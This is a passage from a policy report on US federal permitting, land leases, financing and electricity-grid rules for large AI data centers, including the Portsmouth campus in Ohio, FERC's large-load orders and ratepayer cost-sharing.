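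A project on private land needs no Corps permit if federal law doesn't protect the stream. Without a federal permit, lease or large grant, NEPA doesn't apply, wildlife agencies have no federal decision to consult on, and there is no federal permitting schedule for FAST-41 to speed up. The developer still needs the county's zoning approval and the state's air permit, plus a utility's agreement if the site will draw on the grid. Biden's order would do almost nothing for this project, while Trump's could help in one way, through looser federal standards for the state's air permit.

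If federal law does protect the stream, the developer needs a permit from the Corps. A nationwide permit is enough if the damage is small. Otherwise, the Corps must consider an individual permit, which requires public notice and its own NEPA review. Biden promised that each agency would have staff to handle AI projects, but he did not offer an exemption from these steps. Under Trump's order, the Corps can cover more of the work with nationwide permits, and FAST-41 can set a timetable for the remaining reviews.

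If the developer also sought a $7 billion federal loan, it would cover slightly less than half the cost, so agencies would presume that the loan itself needs no NEPA review, though the stream permit might still need one. Trump set the 50% threshold, which is not in the statute, and a court could decide that the lending agency had enough control over the project to require a review.

Leasing federal land requires a federal decision. Under Biden's order, the developer would have to win the competition, sign the evaluation agreement and match its power use with clean generation. It could not use the turbines as its main supply unless they captured their carbon. Under Trump's order, it could keep turbines without carbon capture, and the department could lease it the land without asking about the models.

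### What agencies changed, and who sued

Agencies have since changed several air and water rules. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, describes some of the changes at EPA. In January 2026 the agency finalized looser standards for smaller "temporary" gas turbines. In July it proposed to end public notice for minor air permits, and it issued guidance that power plants serving data centers off the grid are outside the federal Acid Rain Program. It has also moved to let builders start work before they have an air permit, but only on the parts of a plant that emit nothing. The Corps revised its nationwide permits in January 2026 to name data centers.

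Water permits provide the best evidence of what happens at data center sites. Politico reporters analyzed 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026 and found at least 26 data centers being built in streams and wetlands with streamlined permits (Willson, 2026, *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*). Dozens more had no wetlands permit. One of these is the Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, whose developers withdrew their permit request after concluding that federal law no longer covered the site's wetlands.

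Willson traces the change to a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that sharply reduced the waters under federal protection, and Trump's order doesn't explain most of it. In 2025, EPA told its regulators to apply the ruling even more narrowly, and the Milam County developers later withdrew their request. An Amazon-backed project near Canton, Ohio, got its streamlined permit in August 2025, five months before the Corps added data centers to its nationwide permits by name.

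In the most important federal lawsuit so far, the NAACP, a civil rights group, sued xAI over air pollution from the gas turbines that power its Colossus data center. It alleges that xAI runs more than 33 turbines without the required permits or in breach of emission limits. xAI says the turbines are mobile sources, which don't need those permits, because they sit on trailers and will stay for less than a year. According to Arnold & Porter, the Justice Department has asked to join the case to have it dismissed, citing military operations that xAI supports. The department took no position on whether the turbines break the law. If it wins, that could weaken citizens' right to enforce environmental statutes whenever the government objects, which would help developers more than a faster permit would.

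Most other suits are in state courts or concern state and local decisions. A Virginia court struck down three data-center rezonings because the county had advertised the ordinances before the public could read them. A Minnesota appeals court sent a project back because the city had not justified skipping an impact statement under state law. Developers also sue, mainly over local moratoria, and some towns have repealed their moratoria or settled the suits. Neither presidential order could have prevented any of these disputes. EPA's new rules may also be challenged, and White & Case warned in 2025 that changing regulations could take a long time and end in court.

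### The permitting law of December 2026

An executive order can't rewrite a statute, so Trump needed Congress for the larger changes. He signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (White House, 2026, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*), two days after the House passed it by 249 votes to 176 (Gibbs, 2026, *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*). *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reported that the bill had deeply divided Democrats, although two of its four main Senate authors were Democrats.

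The law covers infrastructure ranging from transmission lines to public transit. It narrows NEPA reviews, reduces the range of waters that need a wetlands permit, lets states take over endangered-species reviews, and makes it harder for a president to cancel permits that an earlier administration lawfully issued. Opponents of energy projects now have 150 days to sue instead of five years, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the bill text that senators released in September, also stated that NEPA requires a procedure but does not require a particular outcome.

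The bill's only rules specific to data centers require them to pay up front for the grid upgrades they need. This restores part of the cost rule that Trump had revoked for federal sites and applies it to data centers on any land. Congress did not restore Biden's evaluation term. Heatmap noted that the bill does not address noise, water use or public concerns about AI itself.

### The case for speed and the objections

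The administration argues that delay makes the United States lose its lead. According to the AI Action Plan, environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure as fast as the country needs. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises on such projects, describes the approvals as potentially expensive and slow in *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*. Wayne D'Angelo, a lawyer for energy and manufacturing companies, told Willson that just working out which streams needed a federal permit used to take an incredibly long time. Frontier AI advances so quickly that losing a year to that question is a serious setback.

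However, obstacles other than federal permits often hold up data centers. The vast majority of canceled projects fail because a town, county or state refuses a permit, Heatmap found from its own project data. Grid connections are also slow, with reported waits commonly running from four to seven years in areas with limited capacity, according to Berkeley Lab research that Gibbs cites. Supporters of the new law can answer that long transmission lines do need federal approval, and that new lines would shorten the wait. Experts expect the law to speed up these lines, according to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026). So the argument that faster federal permitting speeds up construction is good for power lines but considerably weaker for data centers.

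Environmental groups object that faster approval means more pollution and less protection. Earthjustice's *This bill will fast-track the dirty data center buildout* (2026), a campaign page from an environmental law group, warned of harm to clean water, tribal rights, public lands and endangered species. If developers finished every gas plant now planned for a data-center site, emissions from American power generation would rise about 10% from 2025 levels, according to a BloombergNEF estimate cited in Liu and colleagues. Far fewer may be built, since only about 5 GW of the more than 150 GW announced is running. Supporters reply that new transmission lines would let data centers use the grid, including distant wind and solar power, instead of burning gas on site. Earthjustice strongly supports the transmission part of the law. But the law also eases permits for gas pipelines, and developers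 can still choose gas.

The legal objections concern the public's chance to take part. Krista Meredith, a nurse practitioner who lives near the Canton site, learned of the project only after construction equipment had arrived, and the public never had a chance to comment on its one federal permit. More than 120 legal scholars urged House leaders to amend the bill substantially or reject it (Gumm, 2026, *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices*). Supporters said the reforms kept the key environmental and historic-preservation protections (ABC News, 2026, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*). That may be true of what agencies must study, but a neighbor with 150 days to sue has to learn of the approval quickly and find a lawyer.

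Excluding the public can also delay developers. Local governments adopted 80 data-center moratoria in June 2026, more than the 59 in all of 2025, according to a tracker cited by Arnold & Porter. In the November elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, at least 17 of them total bans. Federal permitting can't explain all of this opposition, since residents also worry about noise, water and electricity bills. But people who can't object to a federal agency can still object to their county board, and the new law leaves local zoning power over data centers intact.

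Critics have worried about the use of public land since the week Trump signed the July order (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's Plan to Speed Permitting for AI Criticized Over Land Use*, 2025). The issue briefly stalled the permitting bill in November 2026, when Oregon's two senators objected to the schedule for amendment votes during an effort to keep data centers off public lands (Groetzinger, *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, 2026). After Boulder City, Nevada, blocked a data center in the summer of 2026, the Bureau of Land Management sought to let the developer build on a federal parcel next to the town. Federal land could thus let developers get around a local refusal, though the cost may keep this rare. A RAND review cited by Heatmap found that the energy and construction works for many federal sites could cost as much as the data center itself.

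## The Portsmouth campus in Ohio and the Energy Department's other sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its properties as possible sites for AI data centers. One was the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant near Piketon, in Pike County, Ohio, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. On March 20, 2026, officials and executives broke ground there for a campus that would use about 10 GW in total, roughly eight times as much as Stargate's Abilene site. The ceremony was on federal land, but most of the campus will probably be on private land next to it.

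### How much of the campus is federal

In November 2025 the Department of Energy proposed leasing out 189 acres of the old plant. It used a categorical exclusion for the lease, the quickest route under NEPA, according to its *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025). The department later said that the first phase would occupy those acres.

The developer, SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, began surveying nearby private land in late 2025. In May 2026 it applied for a state permit to build on about 1,016 acres of that land, mostly farmland. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reported that the application placed the entire 10 GW complex on this private land. A spokesperson told Forster that 10 GW was the combined total for both properties and that SB Energy hadn't decided how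 to divide it.

By November 2026 the plan specified 17 data centers. Only two are on federal property, and one of those is a smaller building, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). The layout could still change. SB Energy halved the project area in its permit application that month after concerns about cultural sites (Forster, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, 2026).

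The federal site's main contribution may be its utilities, because the enrichment plant used a great deal of electricity and water for decades. OpenAI (2026), which will rent most of the campus, expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 to run largely on the utility AEP's existing equipment. A developer with working power lines can open years earlier than one that has to wait for new ones. The developers also hope to use the Energy Department's water system.

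The private land needs the longer federal review because construction there would affect streams and wetlands. In June 2026 the campus became the first computing project on the FAST-41 fast track, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The listing covers two data centers on about 1,300 private acres. Agencies have finished two of the four reviews. The Army Corps of Engineers asked for more time, and the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) now gives January 29, 2027, as the estimated completion date, about a month later than first planned.

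### Who builds, who rents and who carries the risk

The Energy Department is the landlord only for the federal part of the site. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease from SB Energy for about 8 GW of computing equipment, which is consistent with 10 GW for the whole facility. Nvidia will supply all the AI chips and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, joining SoftBank and OpenAI as shareholders (NVIDIA (2026)).

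OpenAI pays rent only on finished capacity, so SB Energy, like the developer at Abilene, must borrow against the lease. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, the full campus would cost around $290 billion, including chips. SB Energy was reportedly seeking a stock-market valuation of up to $50 billion, as Deutscher noted, so it can't borrow enough on its own credit. Its lenders depend on rent from OpenAI, a young company with no record of paying rent on this scale for 20 years.

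Nvidia has therefore guaranteed part of OpenAI's obligations on the first 4.25 GW of computing equipment, with an option to add the remaining 3.75 GW. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, if OpenAI misses payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, the owner looks for another tenant or a buyer. Nvidia then generally pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what the new lease or sale brings in. For example, if the guaranteed minimum for some of the buildings were $10 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $4 billion and could then claim it back from OpenAI.

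Nvidia's total payments can't exceed $105 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that it had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion. Nvidia's right to reimbursement would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, a new tenant would also pay less, so Nvidia would owe the most when OpenAI was least able to repay it.

The guarantee takes effect building by building as data centers enter service between 2028 and 2030, according to NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. It does not protect lenders if a building is never finished, so SB Energy and whoever finances it bear that risk.

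Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue each time OpenAI fills the first 4.25 GW with a new generation of Nvidia's chips. Fortune raised the concern that such deals create artificial demand for chips. Nvidia says this is not circular financing, because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is a fair answer as long as OpenAI pays. But Nvidia also says that frontier developers often lack the credit to secure such sites by themselves, so some of Nvidia's future sales depend on its own guarantee.

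In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might offer credit support. At Portsmouth, a chip supplier provided that kind of support.

### The power plant and its doubters

SB Energy plans at least 10 GW of new power generation, including 9.2 GW from natural gas. The gas plants would cost about $33 billion, and new transmission lines and substations another $4.2 billion. The plan relies on $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for the gas plants under the US–Japan trade agreement, in which Japan committed to invest $550 billion in the United States, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The US government's contribution was to negotiate the deal.

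Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, reported that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the power project. The schedule gives them some support. As of August 2026, the developers were seeking approval for a first gas plant of up to about 2 GW. They planned to start construction in early 2027 and run the first units from the third quarter of 2028. The Ohio Power Siting Board must approve both the plant and a 50-mile high-voltage line. The existing grid could supply the first 800 MW, but even with the first plant running, more than 7 GW of the campus would depend on later plants. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the investor newsletter *Route 23, Ohio*, also described the Piketon campus as waiting for its power.

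The developers reply that the 2028 phase can mostly run on the existing grid. The Department of Energy (2026) added in March that the project had already secured equipment with long delivery times, though it named high-voltage gear and not gas turbines. Neither reply covers the years after 2028, when OpenAI itself says that growth will require new power plants and depend on permits, environmental reviews and financing. A delay would hurt SB Energy more than OpenAI, which would owe no rent on unfinished buildings but would have to find compute elsewhere.

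SB Energy has promised to pay for the transmission lines and to sell spare power to the grid. OpenAI says other electricity customers will not pay for any of the grid upgrades.

### 250 permanent jobs per gigawatt

OpenAI forecasts 2,500 permanent jobs, or 250 per gigawatt of whole-facility power and about 310 per gigawatt of computing equipment. SB Energy expects an average salary of about $110,000, for a total payroll of $275 million a year. This would matter a good deal in a rural county, but it is few jobs for the investment. At $290 billion for the campus, each permanent job would take about $116 million of capital.

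Construction would employ many more people for a shorter time. In March the forecast was more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years, and in August it was 35,000 over six years. Data Center Frontier cautions that the 35,000 workers would not all be on the site at once.

### What Pike County asked for

On November 18, 2026, the county commissioners approved a term sheet for a deal with SB Energy. The main payments in the term sheet are as follows (Pike County, 2026).

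| Payment | Amount | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in place of property tax | $1.5 billion | Each building gets a 15-year, 100% property tax exemption |
| Upfront investment | $300 million | A new port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax |
| Guaranteed minimum for local sales tax | $1.5–2.25 billion over 15 years | Terms depend on SB Energy's talks with the state |
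| Fund for the county's project costs | Up to $6 million | Covers documented costs that the project causes |
| Further annual payments to a community foundation | No amount set | Not agreed |

The $1.5 billion depends on SB Energy building all 17 data centers. Only $120 million is fixed, and SB Energy would owe it between signing and September 2029 even if no building were running. The rest is about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. State filings from October 2026 showed a plan for six buildings (Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). If SB Energy stopped at six, the county and the other local bodies that share the money would receive about $607 million over the life of the exemptions.

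The exemption would probably save SB Energy more than the company would pay in return. At an illustrative effective tax rate of 1%, property worth about $540 million would owe $5.4 million a year. Each of the 17 data centers would cost about $17 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost. Much of that is chips, which may not count as real property, but the rest would probably still be worth billions. The county could still gain if SB Energy would refuse to build without the exemption, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it would.

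Forster reported that SB Energy would owe no property tax on the two data centers on federal property because the Energy Department owns the land. The county's terms set a payment for every operating building, so the county might collect money for those two that it could not have raised through property tax.

None of this is binding yet. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the county's lawyers finished the term sheet at 1:30 on the morning of the vote, and that the commissioners first saw it in full at the meeting where they approved it. The county's outside counsel told the meeting that no money would come until the two sides signed a definitive agreement. About 100 people filled a public hearing on November 24, where residents voiced frustrations and complaints. As of WKKJ's report on November 29, the numbers were still negotiable.

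Separately from the county's terms, SB Energy and OpenAI have each promised $40 million for local projects. OpenAI is also offering about 844,000 Ohio students $100 each in credits for Codex, its coding tool. It values the offer at up to $84 million, though providing the credits may cost it less.

### Savannah River, Paducah, Oak Ridge and Idaho

In 2025 the Energy Department chose Savannah River in South Carolina, Paducah in Kentucky, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a site in Idaho as the first four sites to offer to private developers. Portsmouth was not among them.

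The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, asked for proposals for the Savannah River site in September 2025. In July 2026 it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own generation, which would use gas at first and nuclear power later. NNSA (2026) said the selection was not a final lease award.

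The department approved a $100 billion plan for Paducah the same month, Fierce Network reported in *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. The investment firm Brookfield, the energy company NextEra and three local power suppliers plan a 1.8 GW campus with 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, which they expect to finish in 2031. The cost is about $56 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice Epoch AI's typical figure, perhaps because it includes the power plant and batteries. Like Portsmouth, Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant with a long cleanup still under way.

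Fierce Network's account of the program listed developers for Savannah River, Paducah and Portsmouth but none for Oak Ridge or Idaho. Bids for Oak Ridge had been due on December 1, 2025. The department offered about 245 acres there in two areas, one beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the other at the site of K-25, a demolished Second World War enrichment plant.

### What the department asked of its tenants

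The Department of Energy meant to spend little at Oak Ridge. Its solicitation, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), offers the land for lease as it stands and requires the project to be viable without any government contribution, although developers may apply for a federal energy loan. The tenant pays for utilities, permits and any taxes on the project. It must also post a bond to cover demolition, and must restore the land to its original condition when the lease ends.

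Bidders had to include new power generation or a plan to work with a new power project in the region. The K-25 building was a mile from end to end, and part of its site is now a national historical park. The design of a data center there would probably have to let visitors still see how large the old building was.

The security conditions mostly concern ownership. A tenant must be an American entity with majority domestic ownership and control. The department reviews each bidder for foreign influence and monitors the chosen project throughout the lease. Tenants have 15 business days to report a relevant change, such as a new foreign owner. The department can exclude a person or company from the project or end the lease over a serious risk, and the tenant can't appeal. These rules could keep a hostile investor out of a data center, but they don't set a standard for protecting the model weights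 inside it.

SB Energy is a subsidiary of a Japanese group, so it would probably have failed the Oak Ridge ownership test. It came to Portsmouth through the trade deal with Japan instead, as part of which the administration first announced the project in February 2026.

The Energy Department's March fact sheet on Portsmouth lists only siting conditions. SB Energy agreed to help pay for faster cleanup of the old plant, to supply new power and to pay for transmission. In emergencies, the project will cut its electricity use or supply backup power to the local grid.

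Neither that fact sheet nor Oak Ridge's general lease requirements include a condition on AI model safety. NNSA said a Savannah River lease would be subject to "safety and security evaluations", but because Savannah River is a nuclear weapons site, these most likely cover the facility rather than the AI models running in it.

OpenAI says it will use the Portsmouth campus partly to train frontier models. Even if President Biden's order had not been revoked, its model-evaluation term would have covered only two of the 17 planned data centers, so OpenAI could have trained a model in the other 15 without triggering it.

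The Energy Department could still add lease requirements at Oak Ridge. In its solicitation, it reserves the right to impose any requirement needed for a lease to comply with the law or department policy, so a new policy on model evaluations could become a lease term.

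## Electricity for data centers: emergency powers, grid connection and who pays

Bidders for the Oak Ridge site had to bring a plan for new power generation, and developers elsewhere increasingly have trouble getting power. Much of the industry has raised the problem with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Oracle told the commission that getting enough energy was one of its most significant and widespread delays when choosing sites, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Two trade groups for grid technology said that a large new electricity user may take only one or two years to build, while a grid connection in a crowded area commonly takes four to seven.

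PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030. Data centers accounted for 30 GW of the forecast growth, measured as whole-facility power. The utility AES Ohio expected 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak.

Some of this demand will never appear. Developers often request service in several places to compare prices and waiting times, then drop the requests they don't need. Utilities risk building too many lines if they plan for every request, and leaving real data centers waiting if they discount too many.

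### How a data center joins the grid

In PJM's region, a data center arranges its physical connection with the company that owns the local lines. It also needs transmission service, the right to have power delivered across the wider grid. A utility usually applies to PJM for that service on the data center's behalf.

Engineers then model the grid with the new demand added and look for equipment that would overload. They list what the grid would need, with the estimated cost and construction time. Some of the equipment, such as a dedicated substation, serves only the new customer, who pays for it. The rest is "network upgrades" to lines and substations that everyone uses. PJM puts many of these connection requests in the same queue as new power plants.

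The company that owns the lines adds the cost of network upgrades to the total it may collect each year, and its transmission customers, mostly utilities, share that total. State regulators then decide how much of each utility's share households, shops and factories pay.

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, adopted special rules for large users in January 2026. An applicant pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if the request needs a more detailed study. FERC found that the deposits would discourage speculative requests. They may deter small speculators, but the full $310,000 is about 0.002% of the cost of a typical 500 MW data center.

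The operating rules are more demanding. The grid operator must be able to disconnect a large user remotely, and the user can't normally raise or lower its demand by more than 20 MW a minute. A 500 MW data center would therefore need at least 25 minutes to go from zero to full power. These are siting conditions. The grid operator has to know how quickly demand can change, but it doesn't need to know which AI model the chips are training.

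### How an upgrade reaches household bills

Suppose the existing customers in one region have a peak demand of 9,500 MW and pay $500 million a year for transmission. A developer requests another 500 MW, and the grid needs upgrades to supply it. Each year the grid company collects 12% of the price of the upgrades to cover financing, taxes and upkeep. It divides its total costs among customers in proportion to their peak demand, and the region's two million households pay 40% of the existing customers' share.

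Those numbers are illustrative, but a real case offers a rough estimate of the upgrade's cost. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centers, had led to about $12 billion in transmission investment across PJM. At that rate, 500 MW would require $600 million. The table compares this with a $200 million upgrade.

| What happens | Change in a household's yearly bill, $200 million upgrade | Change in a household's yearly bill, $600 million upgrade |
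|---|---|---|
| Data center opens, and all customers share the upgrade's cost | $0.44 lower | $8.68 higher |
| Data center never opens, and existing customers pay for the upgrade | $4.80 higher | $14.40 higher |
| Data center never opens but still pays the normal charge for 500 MW | $0.44 lower | $8.68 higher |
| Data center opens, pays for the whole upgrade and its normal share of the old grid | $5.00 lower | $5.00 lower |

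With the cheaper upgrade, annual costs rise by $24 million to $524 million. The data center accounts for 5% of peak demand and pays $26.2 million, which more than covers the upgrade, so everyone else pays slightly less. With the more expensive upgrade, annual costs rise by $72 million, but the data center's full bill, still 5% of the total, is only $28.6 million. Existing customers pay the remaining $43.4 million of the increase.

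The effect of one data center is only a few dollars a year, but PJM expects dozens of times as much new demand. The example also leaves out the cost of generating the power.

### The energy emergency and the old coal plants

On January 20, 2025, the day before the Stargate ceremony, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. The declaration, Executive Order 14156, relied on the National Emergencies Act and directed agencies to use their existing emergency powers to speed up energy projects. Its definition of energy excluded wind and solar. The order provided no money for power plants, and its practical value depends on emergency procedures in other laws, such as faster permits from the Army Corps of Engineers.

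Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary a stronger power, to order a power plant to run in an emergency. This power does not depend on Trump's declaration. On April 8, 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to streamline its use of this section and to identify regions that might run short of power. In a separate order that day, he promoted coal and asked officials to find places where coal plants could supply AI data centers.

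Since May 2025 the department has used section 202(c) to keep aging plants in Michigan, Indiana, Washington, Colorado and other states "available to operate" past their planned retirement, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). Each order lasts 90 days. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that by March 2026 the department had covered six plants totaling about 4,300 MW, all but one of them coal-fired, and had renewed every order that expired.

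The first of these orders covered the 1,407 MW J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years arranging to replace it. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan after finding that the replacements would be cheaper and cleaner and more than make up for the lost generation, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

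The department argued that the statute covers a "sudden increase in demand" and a shortage of generating facilities, and that rising demand threatened blackouts. Michigan and several environmental groups answered that the statute applies only to imminent emergencies with no other remedy. On September 11, 2026, the court ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The case concerned only the first Campbell order, but the department gave broadly similar reasons for the others, so the ruling probably weakens them too.

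Customers across the Midwest pay for keeping Campbell open. A lawyer for Consumers Energy told the court that the net cost had been $43 million so far, Canary Media reported. In *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, Danis (2026) put the cost at up to $180 million by March 2026. The two figures may not count the same costs. Danis works for a policy institute that filed a brief against the order.

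The orders probably did little for AI developers. Even if all six plants ran at full power, they would meet about a seventh of the demand growth that PJM expected from data centers, and several are on other grids.

### Reactors and federal loans

Trump signed four orders on nuclear power on May 23, 2025. One gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. Another told the Energy Department to put privately funded advanced reactors on its own sites, partly to power AI infrastructure. The orders also set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Large reactors take many years to build, so these would not be ready in time for a data center that opens in 2028.

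Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building a new one. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Constellation had announced the restart in September 2024, when Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The loan can't have prompted that decision, though it may have made the project cheaper.

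The month before, the department guaranteed $1.6 billion in borrowing by a subsidiary of the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. If the guarantee lowers AEP's interest costs, other customers could benefit along with data centers.

### The rule FERC was asked to write

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users to the interstate grid. He acted under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose rules but leaves the final decision to the commission. The proposal covered users above 20 MW, according to FERC's page about the case. Wright raised the possibility of 60-day studies for users that agree to cut their demand when the grid is strained. He also asked whether large users should pay the full cost of their upgrades and whether they should get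 the money back over time through credits. Such credits would make the payment more like a loan, with other customers eventually repaying at least part of it.

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the regional grid operators instead of writing a national rule. It told each operator to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. According to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026), the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". In Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), lawyers argue that this approach lets each region adapt the terms to its own grid and has limited litigation in the past. A developer may therefore face different terms in each region.

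In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large user as one with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. The order does not cover data centers that share a power plant's grid connection, which FERC is dealing with in another case. Its main suggestions were:

- studies that take no more than 60 to 90 days;
- fees and financial commitments that rise as a request advances;
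- a public list of the upgrades that large users need, with their costs;
- faster service for users that agree to cut their demand when the grid is strained;
- a minimum payment, backed by collateral, even if the data center never opens.

The minimum payment would move a region from the second row of the table to the third. It would protect existing customers if a data center never opens, but they could still have to pay for expensive upgrades if it does. FERC said it did not intend to change how regions divide the cost of upgrades. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that consumer advocates from five states objected to this lack of protection from upgrade costs.

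The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. An August outline from PJM (2026) allowed three months to screen out weak requests, eight for the main study and one to complete the agreement. The main study alone would take at least two and a half times as long as FERC had suggested. Studying supply and demand together could still save time later, since a power plant close to a data center may make some upgrades unnecessary.

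Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, described the filings as sweeping. They are still proposals and cannot take effect until FERC accepts them. More than a year after Wright's request, there is no national rule for large users.

State authority also limits what FERC can approve. PJM had separately proposed that, in a shortage, it would first cut off large users that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9 because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). States control which power plants their utilities build and how retail customers share the costs, so FERC can't require every data center to bring its own power.

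### Evidence on prices and blackouts

American electricity rates rose 5% in 2025, Canary Media reported, but data centers were only one possible cause. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared prices across states from 2019 to 2024. States where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. The first row of the table shows the same effect for a cheap upgrade. The researchers linked rising prices mainly to factors such as spending on local power lines, wildfires and the cost of natural gas. Their data end before most of the largest AI sites opened, and the spare capacity that made earlier growth cheap may since have run out.

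The strongest evidence that data centers raise electricity costs comes from PJM's capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. The total cost was $14.7 billion for the year that began in June 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the cost without existing and expected data centers and got about $5.4 billion. By that method, data centers added $9.3 billion, or 63% of the total.

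The recalculation isolates the effect of data centers well because it keeps everything else the same, but this assumes that the supply of power plants would have been the same without them. It also counts demand from data centers that may never open, and it can't separate the effect of fast-growing demand from that of slow connection of new plants. Even so, the auction price applies to everyone's power, so a data center can raise its neighbors' bills even if it pays its own in full.

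The evidence on blackouts relies more on forecasts. In July 2025 the Energy Department projected that the risk of outages could be 100 times higher by 2030. Its model assumed that 104 GW of old plants would close and that only 22 GW of new plants able to run on demand would replace them. Critics considered the assumption about new construction too pessimistic. Even with no closures, the modeled risk rose more than 30-fold, so by the department's estimates, keeping old coal plants open would not solve the problem.

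PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of generating capacity, mainly to cover new data centers. Utilities have since lowered their demand forecasts for large users, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase might be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A 91% cut would mean that much of the apparent shortage came from the forecasts. A risk of shortage remains, because PJM still expects substantial growth in demand over the next 20 years.

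### The companies' promises to pay

Several AI companies promised in early 2026 to keep their data centers from raising other people's electricity bills. In January Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. In February Anthropic promised to pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its sites. On March 4 Trump issued a proclamation on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which data-center developers committed to protect households and other retail customers from higher electricity prices.

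The pledge does not set electricity rates. In a June order, FERC wrote that it was "encouraged" by the pledge, but it found that PJM's rules had no adequate way to stop large users' costs from shifting to others, and it still proposed the mandatory minimum payment.

A promise becomes enforceable when it is part of a contract or a regulated rate. Amazon has signed a construction agreement with AES Ohio, which committed to credit Amazon's payments against the transmission costs that other customers share. Utilities in Illinois and Pennsylvania have filed similar agreements with FERC. Kansas requires large users to make minimum payments toward transmission, but its regulators told FERC that the state can't protect its residents from the cost of regional lines planned for data centers outside Kansas if those data centers never open.

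The permitting law of December 2026 goes further than the pledge because its rule that data centers pay up front for grid upgrades is binding. This rule is closest to the last row of the table. The law's effect will depend on which upgrades regulators attribute to a particular data center, which is hard to decide when one new line serves ten data centers and a growing suburb.

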